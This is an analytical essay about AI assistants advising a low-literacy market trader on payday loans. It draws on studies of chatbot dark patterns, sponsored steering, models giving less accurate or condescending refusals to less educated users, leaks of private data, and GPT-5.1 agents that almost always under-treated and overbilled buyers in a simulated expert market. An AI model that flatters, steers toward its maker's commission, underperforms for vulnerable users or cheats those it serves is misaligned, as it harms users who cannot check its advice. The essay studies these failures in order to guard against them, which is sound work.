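In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) extend the idea of dark patterns from website design to conversation. They sort manipulative replies into those that distort what users believe, prolong their use of the chatbot, push them toward a decision, draw out private information, or hide where an answer came from. Their definition does not require bad intent, because training can produce such replies without anyone planning it.

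The researchers showed 34 people 11 scenarios, each with a manipulative reply and a neutral one. Participants readily noticed false authority, commercial bias, prying questions and groundless agreement. They often missed flattery, politeness and long-windedness, or took them for normal help, especially when they were concentrating on a task or doubted their own judgment. A few preferred the manipulative reply because it was comforting or convenient.

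The study was small, and seeing the two replies side by side probably made manipulation easier to spot than in ordinary use, where the trader hears only one. If she picks Lender A and her assistant says, "Smart choice, you clearly know your business," she may stop asking questions, even though the compliment contains no information about the loan. Shi and colleagues also cite evidence that training models to be warmer makes them more likely to agree with users and less reliable, particularly when users sound vulnerable.

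### Worse answers for less educated users

Some models have also given less accurate information to people who seemed less able to check it. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) gave GPT-4, Llama 3 and an early version of Claude Opus multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions, each preceded by a short biography of the person asking. On the questions about misconceptions, all three models were significantly less accurate for users with little education and for non-native speakers of English. Accuracy fell most for users in both groups.

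Claude also refused to answer almost 11% of the time for less educated foreign users, compared with 3.61% when given no biography. It answered some of the same questions correctly for other people. About 44% of its refusals to less educated users were condescending or mocking. In one reply, it said the terminology seemed to be outside the user's experience in a "small village".

These models are long out of date, and the biographies were mostly machine-written caricatures, which may have exaggerated the effect. A more recent study suggests that part of the problem remains. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) altered the fluency of real requests for writing help and gave 190,911 versions to 34 open-weight models. The models did not copy spelling mistakes, but they mirrored the weaker vocabulary and rhetoric of less fluent requests, and response quality differed substantially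 between the least and most fluent versions. The study measured writing quality, so it does not show whether current models still give such users wrong facts or refuse them more often.

The results complicate all the recommendations so far. The assistant has to take into account that the trader reads little in order to speak to her in plain words, but doing so could also lead it to tell her less. One solution is to use separate models for the content and the wording. The first is given the offers and her stated needs, but nothing about her schooling, and writes the facts and the comparison. The second rewords them for her, and software checks that every figure and condition is still there.

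### Whether disclosing the commission helps

The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is to disclose it. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, a warning and "Sponsored" labels lowered the share of people who chose a sponsored book from 61.2% to 55.5%, but the drop was not statistically significant. A rough 95% interval, calculated from the published standard errors, runs from a drop of 12.5 points to a rise of 1.1. Disclosure may help somewhat, but it leaves most of the effect in place. The researchers also tested the two conditions a few weeks apart, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

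The labels probably failed because they did not change what the chatbot said. It kept praising the sponsored books and criticizing the others, and occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. After the researchers fully explained the experiment, about 5% of participants who had seen the labels gave up their book for a dollar, having first chosen to keep it. The share was about the same among participants who had seen no labels. Apparently people learned from the labels that a book was sponsored but did not realize that the chatbot's advice was biased.

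The assistant should still tell the trader about the commission, and it could make the disclosure more useful by connecting it to the choice: "My maker earns money if you take Lender A. Lender B costs you 1,700 less." Nobody has tested this wording, and it would not make up for a slanted description of the loans.

A neutral comparison seems to work better. Maier and colleagues added one sentence to the user's request, asking the assistant to list every flight in a neutral table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. Sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% among the open-weight models and from 53.0% to zero for the two OpenAI models. The table may not account for the whole drop, since asking only for the cheapest acceptable flight lowered the open-weight figure to 2.4%. The researchers did not test either sentence on the payday loans.

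Few users would think to add such a sentence, so the protection has to be built in. Operator instructions are not reliable enough to provide it. Telling GPT-4o to serve only the customer reduced its sponsored recommendations from 45% to 26%, but in Wu and colleagues' tests, the same kind of instruction made GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommend sponsored flights more often in nearly every case. The assistant's software should produce the comparison itself, with the same facts about each loan in the same order.

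### Withholding information the agent does not need

An agent can't act on a user's wealth if it never learns how rich the user is. When Priyanshu and colleagues blocked access to financial information, the flight gap fell from $198 to $4 for Claude Opus 4.8 and from $177 to $17 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Blocking other traits did not help and sometimes widened the gap. Without employment information, GPT-5.5's insurance gap grew from $122 to $171 a month, perhaps because the model relied more on the financial information it still had.

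The agent can also work out a user's wealth from her messages. After reading two emails, Claude Opus 4.8 had a flight gap of $248, larger than when it could look up her finances directly. With the full inbox, the gap was $59, possibly because other messages diluted the financial ones. A privacy setting that hides a user's income but lets the agent read her inbox therefore gives limited protection.

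However, a loan assistant that knows nothing about the trader's money can't warn her about installments she can't afford. She can solve much of this by stating limits. In Priyanshu and colleagues' tests, a firm price limit nearly eliminated the gap for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The trader could say, "I can pay back at most 950 a week, and I need the money by Friday." Over 12 equal weekly payments, Lender A's loan would cost about 1,033 a week and Lender B's about 917, so only Lender B's is within her limit. Given those two facts, the assistant doesn't need to read her messages to her sister.

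If she doesn't know what she can afford, separate software could calculate a limit from her account and pass on only that number. She should hear the number and be able to correct it. The limit should stay hidden from the lenders, who could otherwise raise their prices to meet it.

### Training agents to be loyal

Developers can also train a model to protect the person it works for. *Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines a loyal agent as one that neither reveals facts an outsider could use against the user nor lets manipulated evidence change its decisions. The study found failures even in leading models. GPT-5.5, for example, disclosed a tenant's budget during a rent negotiation, and fake endorsements and false urgency changed its financial recommendations.

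To train against leaks, the researchers had another model play the outsider and try to work out the user's secrets from the agent's reply. The reward for each reply was:

reward = U − 0.5 × L

U measures how far the reply advances the user's task, and L is the share of private information that the outsider recovered, weighted by how damaging it is. An agent that refuses to talk leaks nothing but gets little reward, because U is low. For manipulation, the reward depended on making the decision supported by the genuine evidence and giving reasons based on that evidence.

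| | Private information leaked | Correct decisions despite manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before → after training | 37.0% → 5.6% | 58.6% → 71.3% |
| Marin-8B, before → after training | 56.6% → 13.0% | 51.6% → 80.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, before → after training | 57.7% → 19.0% | 53.7% → 65.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no loyalty training | 11.3% | 87.9% |
| GPT-5.5, no loyalty training | 19.3% | 84.1% |

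The trained models also became better at their tasks, and false or misleading statements remained rare, at no more than 3.1% of sampled replies. Instructions to be loyal raised Qwen3-4B's rate of correct decisions to 73.2%, more than training did, but slightly lowered GPT-5.5's.

This training would help when Lender A's chatbot asks why the trader needs a loan. A loyal assistant would give the information the application requires without adding that her supplier wants to be paid tonight. But Huang and colleagues treat outsiders as the threat, and their tests do not cover an agent whose own maker earns the commission. Training for that conflict would need examples in which the maker profits from the worse option and the agent is rewarded for recommending the better one. The maker would have to choose to train the agent against its own financial interest, so someone outside the company should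 test the result.

### Comparing advice across matched users

An outside tester can detect steering without knowing how the model works by changing one detail that should not matter and seeing whether the advice changes. Priyanshu and colleagues did this with wealth, Poole-Dayan and colleagues with education, and Liu with the sales message. For the trader's assistant, a tester could run three comparisons:

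| What the tester changes | What stays the same | Signs of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Which lender pays the commission | The trader, her request and both loans | The assistant recommends a different loan or describes the loans differently |
| How rich the trader seems | Her request and her stated limits | Some offers disappear, or the recommended loans cost more |
| How educated or fluent she sounds | The meaning of her request | She hears fewer facts, gets wrong figures or meets more refusals |

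All three are necessary. If the assistant pushes Lender A on everyone, comparing rich and poor traders will show no gap, but moving the commission to Lender B may reveal the problem. The tester should examine the wording as well as the recommendation, because Salvi and colleagues' results suggest that faint praise for the alternative can be enough to sway people.

Testers can use simulated users to find even small effects at low cost. Suppose the assistant recommends Lender A in 10% of conversations when nobody pays a commission and in 15% when Lender A does. By the earlier formula for sample size, a tester needs about 680 conversations of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A trial of that size would be expensive with real borrowers, but software can run it quickly. The requests need to vary, since hundreds of near-copies would provide little independent evidence.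 The tester should also use the version of the assistant that customers use, with the operator's real instructions.

### Advising the trader on Lenders A and B

The model that compares the loans should not be given information about which lender pays a commission. It prompts the trader to say when she needs the money and how much she can repay, and compares the loans on those terms. Separate software then adds the commission disclosure. Hiding the commission from the model would not remove a preference it learned in training, so the outside tests are still necessary.

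If the trader can wait two days, the assistant should recommend Lender B and explain that it costs 1,700 less and leaves her contacts alone. If she will lose her market stall unless she pays rent tonight, Lender A may be the better choice, and the profit to the assistant's maker does not by itself make that recommendation steering. The assistant should then tell her what she would give up for the speed and ask whether the landlord would wait until Lender B's money arrives. It should give the same advice if Lender B paid the commission instead.

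## When to bring in another person, limit the action or refuse

Even after a fair comparison, the trader may want Lender A's loan without fully understanding it. Suppose she can say that she will get 9,700 and pay back 12,400, but after three explanations she still believes that the lender will use her contacts only to reach her. The assistant has reached the three-attempt limit, so it cannot treat her yes as permission to share her contacts. It can still take a smaller step she understands, wait, bring in another person, or decline and tell her why.

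### What speaks for each response

| Response | Example | Works best when | Fails when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead within limits | Borrow 1,000 first, or save the application as a draft | The limit really caps the loss | The first step does all the harm |
| Wait | Ask again tomorrow | There is no deadline | The delay does damage |
| Bring in another person | Call her sister or a debt adviser | The loss is large, or the agent's maker gains | Nobody suitable is free, or the helper also gains |
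| Decline and say why | Leave the application unsent | The loss is ruinous or permanent | She needs the result more than she needs the protection |

The same loss is more serious for a poorer user. Lender A's loan costs the trader 1,700 more than Lender B's. If she can spare 950 a week, as in the earlier example, that is almost two weeks of spare income, though a richer user might hardly notice it. A spending cap should therefore depend on what the user can afford to lose.

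Capping a loan limits how much money the borrower can lose but doesn't protect her data, because Lender A can copy her whole contact list for a loan of 1,000 as easily as for one of 10,000. The limited action also needs its own authorization, so she has to understand what the smaller loan costs. A trial period limits the user's commitment only if it ends automatically. If she would have to remember to cancel, the agent should schedule the cancellation when she signs up.

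Waiting makes sense when the help it brings is worth more than the delay costs:

p · S > W

Here p is the chance that help changes the decision, S is the amount the change would save, and W is the cost of waiting for help. Suppose the trader can speak to an adviser tomorrow and loses 300 in profit for each day without stock, so W is 300. Switching to Lender B would save her 1,700, but she would lose 600 from two more days without stock, so S is 1,100. Waiting is worthwhile if the adviser has more than about a 27% chance of changing her mind. This calculation leaves out her contacts. Including them would raise S and lower the threshold.

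If the agent's maker gains from the choice, the agent's view that a risk is small deserves less trust. In that case, the maker should set the limits in advance, and the helper should come from outside the company.

Medical research also matches protection to risk. *Protecting Vulnerable Research Subjects in Critical Care Trials* (Silverman, 2011) describes a framework for patients who may be too ill to decide for themselves. Even a low-risk procedure requires a plan for assessing whether they can. A riskier one that might benefit the patient also requires an independent person to monitor the patient. Each procedure is considered separately, so a promising treatment can't justify a dangerous test done only for research. The riskiest procedure then determines the safeguards for the whole study. Similarly, the cash from Lender A doesn't justify copying the trader's contacts. Because the copying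 is permanent, it should determine how much protection the whole application gets.

### What an impartial witness hears, attests and signs

Clinical trials also have a set procedure for people who cannot read. It appears in the current Good Clinical Practice guideline, E6(R3), from ICH, an international body that sets common standards for drug trials. ACRP's *Impartial Witness* gives the guideline's definition: someone independent of the trial, whom the people involved in it cannot unfairly influence, who attends the consent process and reads the consent form and any other written information. The procedure has four steps:

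1. The witness attends the entire discussion, in person or remotely.
2. Someone reads the form to the participant and explains it.
3. The participant agrees aloud, and also signs and dates the form if able to.
4. The witness signs and dates the form.

By signing, the witness attests that someone explained the information accurately, that the participant apparently understood it, and that the participant consented freely. The witness doesn't decide for the participant or advise on whether to join. People who cannot consent for themselves, such as young children, need a legal representative to decide for them.

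*SUCCEED Africa* (Greenley, Tamambang and colleagues, 2024) sets out a witnessed consent procedure for a study in Sierra Leone, Nigeria, Zimbabwe and Malawi. The researcher plays the participant and a witness a standard recording of the information in the local language, then answers questions. The participant marks the form with a thumbprint or an X, and both the witness and the researcher sign. Wherever possible, participants get at least 24 hours to decide.

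An agent could copy much of this procedure, because the witness can attend by phone. The witness would hear the prepared explanation, the trader's answers and her decision, and could read the lender's terms to check that the assistant hadn't misrepresented them. But the procedure was designed for people who can't read a form, not for people who still misunderstand it after hearing it explained. An honest witness could not sign for the trader yet, because she has just shown that she doesn't understand what happens to her contacts. She first needs someone who can explain it better, and if she then answers correctly, a witness can confirm it.

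### How well witnesses work

The evidence on witnesses comes mostly from interviews, which can reveal problems but can't show whether a witness improves understanding. Ssali, Poland and Seeley (2016), in *Exploring informed consent in HIV clinical trials*, interviewed 63 people connected with two trials in Uganda. Participants said that an adult who couldn't write might be embarrassed to have a witness from his own community, where people might look up to him as an elder. Some researchers would accept any witness the participant agreed to, while others wanted someone who knew and cared about the participant. Members of the ethics committee said they found it hard to confirm that a witness had been there and understood the study.

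Witnesses may also misjudge whether someone has understood. One researcher interviewed for *Linguistic and Cultural Challenges in Communication and Translation* asked witnesses whether participants had understood, and three or four times excluded someone because the witness said no. According to the paper, nobody knows how witnesses reach such judgments or how often they are right. For a loan, the trader's own answers are better evidence of her understanding than a witness's impression.

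Finding a witness can be hard too. In *informed consent process* (2010), an online discussion among people who work on trials, one contributor describes a couple who wanted to join a study but couldn't read. None of the other patients or their companions that day could serve as a literate witness, so the clinic had to turn the couple away. Others who couldn't read sometimes offered to fetch a daughter who could, but these daughters were still schoolgirls.

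In some places, no witness is impartial. *Challenges of informed consent during a political crisis* (Mishra and Gaitonde, 2020) describes a study of Muslim workers who recycled electronic waste in a south Indian city. When India passed a new citizenship law in December 2019, the workers became afraid to sign anything, though they were still willing to take part. The ethics committee suggested spoken consent in front of an independent witness. But everyone nearby who could have served was also a potential participant, and a stranger might have frightened the workers and would have learned who had taken part. The researcher already paid a local guide, but his familiarity with the workers could have put subtle pressure on them.

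A standing list of witnesses can solve part of the problem. In a Gambian vaccine trial, described in *Study protocol for a phase 1/2, single-centre, double-blind, double-dummy, randomized, active-controlled*, the community is asked to recommend witnesses, for example through the village head. The witnesses attend in rotation and must be fluent in English and the local language. An agent's maker could fund a similar list of witnesses available by phone, as long as another organization chose them.

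Another option is to record the conversation. *A comparative study of the informed consent process* (Figer, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2017) compared participants in a Mumbai rabies trial who joined before and after India's drug regulator began to require video recordings of consent. The 21 people with recorded consent scored 40.3 out of 48 on a test of understanding, and the 17 without it scored 34.8. However, the recorded conversations averaged 68 minutes, compared with 50 for the others, and the researchers tested the participants with recorded consent after about 15 months rather than 27. The extra time or fresher memories might explain the difference. A recording of the trader's answers would let an adviser check them later, but recording alone wouldn't detect that her brother was whispering them to her.

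### Relatives, advisers and the agent's maker

Many people want their families involved. *Exploring the consent process among pregnant and breastfeeding women* (Ssali, Namugumya and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 56 people about a vaccine trial in Kampala. Women usually had a week to discuss the trial at home, and most joined only after consulting their husbands. One also asked her mother, who explained that today's vaccines had gone through similar trials. The trader's sister might help in the same way, especially if she has borrowed from Lender A herself.

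But a helper can become the person who decides. One woman told Ssali and colleagues that if her husband said no, she couldn't do otherwise. A village health worker warned that a husband might become violent if he found out his wife had joined a trial. Other women objected to witnesses because they wanted privacy: "Some things need to be hidden." The assistant should ask the trader in private whom she wants to involve and what that person may hear. It should not contact a relative by default, even one she has listed as an emergency contact.

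There is also a danger that a brother who learns she can borrow 10,000 will want some of it or, if he usually handles her phone, take out the loan himself. The assistant should pause and try to speak to her alone if it hears someone else answering for her, if the loan is going to someone else's account, or if she suddenly changes her mind after a helper joins. It shouldn't accuse anyone, because these signs don't prove abuse and a sister who answers for her may be translating.

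Relatives can also be mistaken about what someone wants. Silverman explains that people who decide for a patient should try to choose what the patient would have chosen, but often don't know what that is. Relatives of critically ill patients may also be too distressed to decide well. The trader can speak for herself, so a helper should explain the loan and let her make the decision and give the final answers.

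The maker's own staff are a poor choice of helper when the maker earns a commission, even though they are the easiest to arrange. *APOS*, the protocol for a trial of antibiotics in jaw surgery, excludes any witness who depends on the sponsor, the trial site or the investigators. The same rule would exclude the maker's call center. Paying an outside adviser is acceptable if the fee is the same whichever loan the trader takes, and the same if the trader takes none.

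Who picks the adviser also matters. In a commentary on Mishra and Gaitonde's case, Srivatsan asks why a community should trust a witness chosen by a researcher it doesn't trust. The protocol in *A Web-Based Intervention to Reduce Decision Conflict Regarding HIV Pre-Exposure Prophylaxis* lets participants bring a literate adult with no connection to the research team or ask for a staff member from outside the study. The trader should have the same choice between someone she knows and an independent adviser. If she picks a relative who knows nothing about loans, she might want an independent adviser too.

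### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 29, 2026) explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values behind the new version: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Minimizing harm includes taking account of the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. Supporting human agency means making people better able to understand, choose and act for themselves.

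The trader's case is difficult because these values don't settle it. She intends to borrow from Lender A today, and a foreseeable consequence is that she will give up her contacts without realizing it. Respect for her agency is a reason both to explain more and to let her choose. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons, so a model doesn't learn from them what to do in difficult cases.

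OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec told models to identify actions that depend on assumptions about the user's intent and to ask clarifying questions where appropriate. That helps when an agent doesn't know what the user wants, but the trader has made her wishes clear without understanding what they involve. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* also states an intention to optimize responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue. But developers can direct their own products within OpenAI's boundaries, so this may not stop a developer from earning a commission on loans.

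*Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out the values and behavior Anthropic wants from Claude, and Anthropic uses it in training. According to a passage quoted by Mowshowitz in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Claude should either help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short, and it must not quietly do a worse job. Claude may keep its reasons for declining to itself if it thinks that wise, but it must be open that it isn't helping.

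For the trader, openness without reasons is not enough. If the assistant says only that it can't submit the application, she may think that the lender has rejected her or that the app is broken. It should tell her what went wrong and what she can do next:

> "I have not sent this application. The lender did not turn you down. I could not make clear to you what the lender can do with the names and numbers in your phone, and you cannot undo sharing them. I can call someone you choose, apply to the other lender, or tell you how to apply without me."

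It is unclear how reliably agents would stop in a case like this. OpenAI has said that its current models do not yet fully meet the updated Spec, according to a Chinese news report (凤凰网, *OpenAI重构AI模型指南*, 2026). Tang and colleagues found that Operator often asked before sensitive actions, but they didn't test how it responds to a user who has plainly misunderstood. A better test would use pairs of simulated users who want the same loan. One in each pair would answer every question correctly, and the other would get the same point wrong three times. The tester would report how often the agent goes ahead for each kind of user.

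### Protection and exclusion

Refusing stops the assistant's maker from profiting from the trader's confusion, which is an obvious form of exploitation. It also gives the maker a reason to explain better, since each failed explanation costs it a commission. And, as Bromwich argued, a mistaken refusal usually means only a missed benefit.

But people may badly need that benefit, and those who fail the questions often have the fewest alternatives. How many people a refusal rule excludes depends heavily on how good the explanation is. Nearly all the patients in Sudore and colleagues' study eventually passed when staff explained the material to them. In Ma and colleagues' study, software sent parents back to the same text, and most of those parents failed again. A company that only repeated its text and then refused everyone who failed would mostly be excluding people because of its own poor explanation.

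Judgments about who can decide are also inconsistent. Silverman describes two opposite errors: taking the decision away from patients who can make it, and accepting consent from patients who can't. In one hospital network, the share of critically ill trial participants who gave their own consent ranged from 0% to 16.3% across centers. Some of that variation may reflect how ill the patients were, but many centers had no specific plan for assessing them. Agents could be inconsistent too. An early version of Claude refused less educated foreign users more often than others. The trader's failure to understand one term of a loan doesn't show that she can't make decisions. Greenley and colleagues presume that people with psychosis can consent unless there is evidence otherwise, and the trader deserves at least the same presumption.

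A refusal may not protect her, because she could go straight to Lender A, which has no reason to mention Lender B or check whether she understands. If a user can fill in the form herself, the assistant has only declined to act for her, and she is still free to apply. But a user who can't read the form may depend on the assistant to get any loan, so for her a refusal comes closer to a ban on borrowing.

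Whether a refusal is paternalistic depends on the reason for it. If the trader understands that Lender A costs 1,700 more and takes her contacts, and she still prefers it, the assistant may disagree but should not stop her. If it refuses because she doesn't know what she is agreeing to, it isn't overriding her choice, because she hasn't yet made one.

### Authorizing on trust

One participant in Ssali, Poland and Seeley's study asked to sign the consent form before hearing the information because he trusted the researcher. The trader might likewise tell the agent, "I don't follow the part about my phone, but I trust you. Go ahead." People reasonably say this to surgeons and mechanics. Someone who knows the limits of her knowledge and relies on a good adviser is using her judgment. An agent that insisted on full understanding would deny her a freedom that everyone else has.

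But people can trust someone for the wrong reason. Silverman discusses the "therapeutic misconception", in which trial participants believe that researchers choose procedures to suit them personally, as their own doctors would. In a study of more than 270 trial participants, 70% showed it. Their trust may have rested on a mistake about whose interests the researchers were serving. The trader would make a similar mistake if she trusted her assistant without knowing that its maker earns a commission. Plain statements can help. In early gene-transfer trials, the misconception was significantly less common among patients who had consistently heard that they were unlikely to benefit.

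Trust is a good enough basis for authorization under these conditions:

1. The user knows which point she doesn't understand and roughly how badly it could turn out.
2. The adviser she trusts gains nothing from her choice, or gains the same whatever she chooses.
3. The adviser is competent, and someone independent has checked its record.
4. She could recover from the worst likely outcome.
5. If the advice is bad, she can complain to someone who has the power to put things right.

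The assistant fails the second condition if its maker earns a commission from Lender A. Disclosing the commission would not be enough, so the maker would have to give it up on this loan. The trader's sister may meet the second condition but fail the third if she has never borrowed from a lender like this.

The trader's contact list contains other people's names and numbers. Even if her trust is well placed, her customers haven't agreed to let a lender call them about her debts. If her phone lets her share selected contacts, the assistant should offer to share only the contacts who have agreed to it.

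### A proposed rule

The following rule is this reference's own proposal, and nobody has tested it. It applies when a user still misunderstands an important point after three attempts:

1. Remove the term she doesn't understand, or find an option without it that meets her need.
2. If that is impossible, offer a smaller step that she does understand. She must be able to undo it, or its worst outcome must cost no more than one week of her spare income.
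3. If no such step would help, wait and bring in a person of her choice, provided that the help is likely to be worth the delay. If the agent's maker gains from the action, someone independent of the maker must also take part.
4. If help can't arrive in time, go ahead only if a delay threatens her health, home or livelihood, and only if her trust meets the five conditions.
5. Otherwise, decline. Tell her which point caused the problem, save the work, and explain how she can continue without the agent.

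The limit of one week's spare income is a judgment call, and people with no savings may need a lower one. The threat in the fourth step must come from the user's own account of her situation. A notice on a lender's website that an offer is about to expire does not count.

### Applying the rule to the loan

The trader understands the money but not what happens to her contacts. Lender B's loan doesn't involve her contacts, and two days without stock would cost her less than she would save. The assistant therefore needs only the first step of the rule. It suggests Lender B, checks that she knows she will get 10,000 and pay back 11,000, and applies if she says yes.

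If the trader insists on Lender A, a smaller loan wouldn't solve the problem, because the lender would still copy her contacts. The assistant should keep the application as a draft and arrange a call the next day with an independent adviser, and with her sister if the trader wants her there. If the trader can then explain correctly that Lender A would copy her contacts, and still prefers it, the assistant should apply. Otherwise, it should decline to apply.

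#### A medical emergency

Suppose the trader's son needs an operation tonight and the clinic requires 9,000 before starting. Lender B's money would arrive too late. The assistant should first ask Lender A to lend without the contacts, and help the trader ask the clinic to start with a smaller payment. It should also call her sister and an independent adviser at once, since even ten minutes might be enough to explain the point.

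If none of this works, the assistant may submit the application on trust, under four conditions. The borrower has to say what she will owe and show that she knows the lender will take information from her phone that she can't get back. The assistant's maker has to give up the commission. The debt also has to be one she can recover from, which is the hardest condition to meet because Lender A's payments come to about 1,033 a week, 83 more than she can spare. She would be about 1,000 short over 12 weeks, so the assistant should tell her this and ask how she would cover the gap. She can recover from the debt if her sister can lend her the 1,000 or if she can sell something she could manage without.

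If she cannot cover the gap, the rule requires the assistant to decline, which seems wrong because the operation may matter far more than the debt. When a life is at stake, the fourth condition should not apply, because no financial loss is as bad as the loss she is trying to prevent. The other conditions should still apply, since they stop the lender and the assistant's maker from exploiting the emergency.

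ICH's guideline has a comparable exception. If a patient can't consent in an emergency and no representative is available, researchers may enroll the patient only under safeguards that an ethics committee has already approved, and must inform the patient or a representative as soon as possible. The assistant's maker should likewise write its emergency rules in advance and have outsiders approve them. Since the trader is awake and can answer, the assistant can shorten its explanation in an emergency but should still give one. The next day, it should go over the loan with her again and check whether repaying early would save her money.

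#### No Lender B

If there is no emergency but Lender A is the only lender, the trader has to choose between its loan and no loan. Stock that costs 9,700 would have to sell for at least 12,400, a markup of about 28%, to cover the repayment. The trader knows better than the assistant whether she can sell at that price, so the assistant should ask her.

The trader loses 300 a day while she waits, but an adviser might find a savings group or a supplier who gives credit, so the assistant should wait a day for help. If she still doesn't understand what the lender can do with her contacts, the assistant should decline. A few more days without stock would hurt her, but she can make up lost sales later, whereas she can't take back her customers' numbers once the lender has them. If the stall would close without the loan, her livelihood is at stake, and the assistant should consider going ahead on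 trust, as it would in the medical emergency. The fourth condition would then apply in full, because she could also lose the stall if she can't repay the debt.

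## Who bears the loss when the user could not check

Suppose the assistant recommends Lender A and the trader says yes. A month later, her sister points out that Lender B's loan would have cost 1,700 less. The trader could have waited two days for the money, but the assistant never asked. The loss falls either on the trader or on someone else, most likely the assistant's maker or the lender. Who bears it also affects the advice, because a company that has to pay for bad advice has a reason to give better advice.

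### A market where buyers cannot judge the work

Economists call a service a credence good if the buyer can't judge its quality or necessity even after receiving it. A driver whose car runs again still doesn't know whether it needed a new gearbox. Loan advice is similar, since a borrower who gets her money may never learn what the other lenders offered.

Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, study a standard model with four experts and four buyers. Each buyer's problem is equally likely to be big or small, and only the expert can tell which. Solving it is worth 10 to the buyer. An expensive treatment costs the expert 6 and solves either problem, while a cheap one costs 2 and solves only a small problem. Experts post a whole-number price for each treatment, and a buyer who hires an expert must accept the treatment and the bill. A buyer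 who hires no one gets 1.6.

With no rules, a selfish expert always gives the cheap treatment and bills for the expensive one. If the bill is *p*, the buyer's average result is:

0.5 × (10 − p) + 0.5 × (−p) = 5 − p

Buyers expect this and walk away unless 5 − p is at least 1.6, so they will pay no more than 3.

Suppose instead that buyers can verify which treatment they got. The expert can no longer bill for a treatment they didn't give, but can still choose whichever treatment earns more. Buyers can protect themselves by hiring only experts who earn the same profit on both. At prices of 3 and 7, the expert makes a profit of 1 either way and has no reason to give the wrong treatment.

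The last possibility is liability, which means the expert must solve the problem. The expert still bills every buyer for the expensive treatment, and competition brings that price down to 5. Since the treatments cost 4 on average, the expert again makes 1.

| Prediction | No rules | Treatment verifiable | Expert liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price the buyer pays | 3 | 3 or 7 | 5 |
| Big problems solved | No | Yes | Yes |
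| Buyer's average gain | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Expert's average gain | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total market income | 12 | 24 | 24 |

Liability can replace the buyer's ability to check because it removes the profit from neglecting a big problem. An expert who isn't liable saves 4 by giving the cheap treatment for a big problem, and the buyer loses 10. When the expert is liable, the buyer needs to know only the price. She doesn't have to understand the diagnosis or find out which treatment she received.

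Verification requires more of her. If an approval screen shows the exact terms of Lender A's loan, the trader knows what she is getting, but not whether a better loan was available. In the model, verification works only because buyers also look at what the expert earns from each option. The equivalent for the trader would be an assistant whose maker earns the same whichever loan she takes, for example through a flat fee.

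Liability depends on someone being able to show afterward that the problem was not solved. Erlei and Meub note that fraud or negligence by an expert is often impossible to prove. A written record of the trader's request, made before the assistant opened any website, would help. If the record shows that she wanted the cheapest loan and could wait until Friday, an outsider can see that Lender A's loan was the wrong recommendation.

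### What AI agents did in this market

Erlei and Meub then had GPT-5.1 play both the experts and the buyers. They ran 600 markets in which the agents met only once, with 50 markets for each combination of the three sets of rules and four versions of the expert's goal. They gave the experts either no goal or an instruction to maximize their own payoff, to care only about fairness, or to maximize the combined payoff of expert and buyer.

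With no rules, buyers avoided every kind of expert except those maximizing the combined payoff, who charged so little that they lost money. Experts with no stated goal behaved like the selfish ones and always planned to give the cheap treatment and bill for the expensive one.

With verification, the self-interested experts charged about 5 for the cheap treatment and 9 for the expensive one. They earned 3 either way and had no reason to cheat, but no buyer hired them. The experts with no stated goal charged about 4 and 7, so they earned more from the cheap treatment and planned to give it to everyone. The buyers looked at the prices and ignored the experts' incentives, and all of them hired this second group, even though their expected gain was only 1, less than they would have got by walking away.

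Liability protected buyers from neglect but not from high prices. Every buyer hired an expert and every problem was solved, but the selfish experts and those with no stated goal charged about 8, which left their buyers with 2 instead of the predicted 5.

In a longer version without liability, the same agents met for 16 rounds. Erlei and Meub compared the results with a 2011 experiment in which Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter had people play almost the same game. In the versions with reputation, buyers could recognize experts who had treated them before.

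| Big problems given the cheap treatment | People | GPT-5.1, no stated goal | GPT-5.1, self-interested |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 73% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Reputation | 64% | 86.7% | 100% |
| Verification | 53% | 100% | 97% |
| Both | 36% | 99.4% | 100% |

People cheated less when buyers could verify the treatment or remember the expert. Most of the agents still cheated, because buyers kept coming back once prices were low enough. Instructions to be fair or to maximize the combined payoff nearly eliminated this kind of cheating.

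The income figures are harder to interpret because differences between the sets of rules may partly reflect luck in which problems buyers had. If half the problems are big and every buyer gets the cheap treatment, the market can achieve at most 32% of the possible gain over everyone walking away. Erlei and Meub report 47% for the agents with no stated goal and no rules, even though 99.8% of big problems got the cheap treatment. More than half of those buyers' problems must therefore have been small, although the model assumes an even split.

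The study also covers only one model, now a year old, and newer ones may reason better about incentives. But it is still a reason not to rely on the trader's assistant to check the lender's, because an assistant that looks only at prices can pick a cheap-looking offer from a company that profits by cheating her.

### When a signature binds someone who could not read

Courts faced this problem long before AI agents existed. The details vary by country, but in England, Australia and the United States a signature generally binds the signer, even if she did not read the document. In the English case *L'Estrange v Graucob* (1934), a café owner signed an order form for a cigarette machine without reading the small print, which excluded any warranty. When the machine failed, she sued and lost, because she had signed the form and nobody had tricked her into it.

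A tap on "Allow" can have the same effect. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, software can form a contract even if nobody reviewed the terms. If the trader lived in one of these places, she would by default owe Lender A 12,400.

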